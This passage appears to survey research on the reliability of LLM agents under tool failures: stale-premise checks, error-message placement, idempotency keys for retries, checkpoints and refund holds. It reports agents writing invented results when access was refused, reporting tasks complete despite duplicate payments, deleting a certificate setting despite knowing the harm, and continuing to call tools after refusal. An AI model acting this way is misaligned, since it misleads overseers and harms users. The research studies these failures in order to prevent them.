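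| Check | Unsafe actions, share of all cases | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safely completed, share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the action | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the action's premises still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

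The last three checks run in the same database operation as the action, so nothing can change between the check and the action. The separate check was useless here because the researchers made every change between that check and the action. When changes came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions.

Checking the premises gave the best results and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, but someone has to list the premises. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that weren't on the list, such as a new job starting to use a file marked for deletion, and the check missed all five. The cruder test for changes in the record caught three.

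A false premise can also come from another agent's unconfirmed note. The system in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocks irreversible calls, such as refunds, while any note in the agents' shared memory is awaiting confirmation. The test set combined 60 traps with 30 harmless cases, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. All nine methods tested allowed 91% to 98% of legitimate actions. In 24 further refund episodes, *MemTX* caused no harm with any of five models, while the closest competing method caused harm in a quarter of them with GPT-5.5. But the version of the check used with these models tests only whether any note is pending, which doesn't establish that someone has confirmed the facts behind a particular refund.

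Agents may need a check on corrections as well. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for faults in finished work when the agents couldn't settle the question from their files. The worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. One agent deleted a certificate setting even though it had recognised that this would disable a site's secure connections. A gate in the scaffold that responded to warning signals during the run cut the harm by 74%.

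Interrupting an agent at every error would be wasteful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors from the same runs. The agent recovered from the later error unaided in 56.8% of the pairs, and in 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. However, runs with only a partial recovery finished the task about as often as runs with none.

### How a tool failure reaches the agent

The wording of a block or error message affects what an agent does next. When Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions by four small models, the models tried again 48.2% of the time if told only that the record had changed, and 1.6% of the time if told which premise had failed and what the record now contained.

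Where the message appears in the conversation also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of tool failure. The model should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the value after an error that names a bad one, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access. The study kept the error and the advice the same but varied where they appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

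When the tool's result contained an ordinary error message, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's message, those five models responded correctly to temporary faults and bad values almost every time.

The same change caused another model to fail. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after it was refused access, and it did so in all 60 cases even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the note came in a new user message after the failed call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. For the other models, the two new formats worked about equally well on average.

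Woo and colleagues also inserted failures into real coding sessions. When they kept the failed call and added a message with instructions on what to do, the share of correct next actions rose from about 21% to 56% for one Qwen model and from 23% to 58% for another. These gains therefore measure how well models follow advice about an error, not how well they diagnose one.

Software has to recognise an error before it can give the right advice. The researchers built the new format into the program that runs the model and tested it on two public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference. The program gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. Software that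 was given the exact fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points.

A small test with a coding agent shows why stopping matters. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the new format, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the format, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five. The format adds little computation, typically about 1,100 reprocessed tokens per failure in real sessions.

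### Retrying without paying twice

The advice given to the model for temporary faults was that a retry should succeed, which is dangerous for payments. After a timeout, the refund agent doesn't know whether its payment failed, succeeded without a reply, or is still being processed, so a retry could pay the refund twice. Woo and colleagues recommend giving the retry advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

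The usual precaution is to check whether an action succeeded before retrying it, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how much this helps in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the request was still in transit, since an agent that checked and found no payment, for example, would send another, and both would go through.

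An agent waiting for a reply can't tell a delayed request from a lost one, because it sees the same evidence in both cases until the delayed request arrives. If it would retry a lost request, it will also retry a delayed one, and better reasoning can't prevent this. The agent can avoid duplicating the action only by waiting longer than the longest possible delay before it retries, or by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label, to the request and any retry. The service carries out each label's request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

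Li compared the two remedies with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Action happened exactly once | Average simulated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Service accepts keys | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Service accepts keys and software attaches them | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

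In a broader comparison, offering keys on every action cut duplicates across all faults from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Agents rarely noticed the problem, and they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Being able to check sometimes led to more duplicated actions. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look an action up, they usually asked a person, who knew the answer.

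An optional key protects only the requests that include one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in its web interface but makes it optional in its interface for agents' tools. If an agent sends a purchase through the tool interface without a key, a retry can repeat both the payment and the order.

Unlike Li, who injected faults, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that arose naturally when agents wrote code to operate simulated apps. A block of code might add an item to a cart, save an address and then crash before placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again, even though the first two actions have already happened. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries do harm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries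 they confirmed, 20 repeated an action, four deleted data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm.

Keys made little difference in their small test. Six of 17 runs did harm without keys, five did with them, and seven did when the software rejected any action that lacked a key. The model often gave a new key to an action it had already carried out. Li's agents did much better, probably because most were newer models resending a single call, whereas this test used a small model that rewrote whole blocks of code.

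Software could instead build the key from the content of the call, but identical calls aren't always duplicates. If a customer returns two identical $15 mugs on different days, the second refund looks like a repeat of the first. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, keys built from content would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, they would also have matched actions that the task required. Li's suggestion avoids this problem by having the scaffold assign one key to each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

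### Restoring an earlier state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, from which the agent can continue after a crash. As *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the agent's effects on the world. This is how a restored refund agent pays twice:

1. The scaffold saves a checkpoint that records the refund as approved but unpaid.
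2. The agent sends the payment, and the money leaves the shop's account.
3. The scaffold crashes before it saves another checkpoint.
4. After the restart, the agent reads that the refund is approved but unpaid.
5. It sends the payment again.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the same sequence in an invoice-payment workflow. To prevent it, the scaffold has to create the key and save it in the checkpoint before the first payment, because a key created after the restart would be new to the payment service.

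Such duplicates can be hard to detect. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested a workflow framework that was documented to resume without repeating completed work. The first step finished, the framework saved a checkpoint, and the second step failed. After the restore, the framework ran the first step again. Its internal counter still ended at the correct value, 11, because the framework had rebuilt the state from the beginning. Only the record of outside effects showed that the step had run twice.

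If a payment has already gone out twice, the agent can compensate with a new action that offsets the duplicate. In the saga pattern, which dates from 1987, each step has a compensating action, and after a failure the system runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a list of the actions taken.

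Compensation leaves traces, so Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Compensation also requires knowing which actions took effect. An agent that guesses may delete something that already existed, as happened in four of Trofimov and Novikov's cases. Restoring the state doesn't remove the cause of an error either. When researchers restarted small models' failed searches from just before the mistake, only about one in six succeeded.

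### Provisional actions at the threshold

An action is easier to cancel before it takes effect. The system in *Cordon* (2026) holds outside effects until it has checked the whole group of actions they belong to. Once it releases them, it can only record or compensate for them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes buffering actions that software can reverse and sending the others, such as emails, through a separate approval process.

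A provisional action changes the refund agent's costs at the threshold. Suppose the shop can approve a refund but hold the money for a week. The hold costs $2 in handling and goodwill, and the shop discovers 80% of frauds in time to cancel the refund. The expected cost of a hold is then $2 + 0.20 × $90 × p, or $2 + $18p.

| Fraud probability | Approve | Hold | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | $1.80 | $2.36 | $9.80 |
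| 0.10 | $9.00 | $3.80 | $9.00 |
| 0.40 | $36.00 | $9.20 | $6.00 |

At the old threshold of 0.10, holding a claim costs $3.80 instead of $9. The agent should approve claims below about 0.028, refuse those above about 0.286 and hold the rest. If claims are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this saves an average of about $0.67 per claim.

As with the $5 reviewer, errors of 0.02 cost about $0.02 per claim in total. The hold helps more with large errors. If the correct probability is 0.40 and the agent estimates 0.05, a single threshold leads it to approve the claim, which costs $30 more than refusing. With the hold available, the same mistake costs $3.20 more than refusing. But if the agent estimates 0.01, it still approves the claim outright. The shop could prevent this by holding every refund, which would cost at most $2 per claim.

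Paying half of every borderline claim saves nothing on average if the harm from each mistake is also halved. At 0.10, the expected cost is $4.50 for the half the agent pays plus $4.50 for the half it refuses, which is still $9. Partial actions reduce expected harm when harm grows faster than the size of the action, or when they give the agent time to learn more. Partial braking by Uber's test car would have helped for the first reason, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed.

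The hold saves money only because it gives the shop time to find frauds. At 0.10, it costs less than either other action only if the shop finds more than 22% of frauds in time. If nobody investigates during the week, the hold costs $2 more than approving the claim. It also has to end before the payment becomes final. *MemTX* labels each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can't represent a refund that is reversible when the agent sends it but irreversible once it settles.
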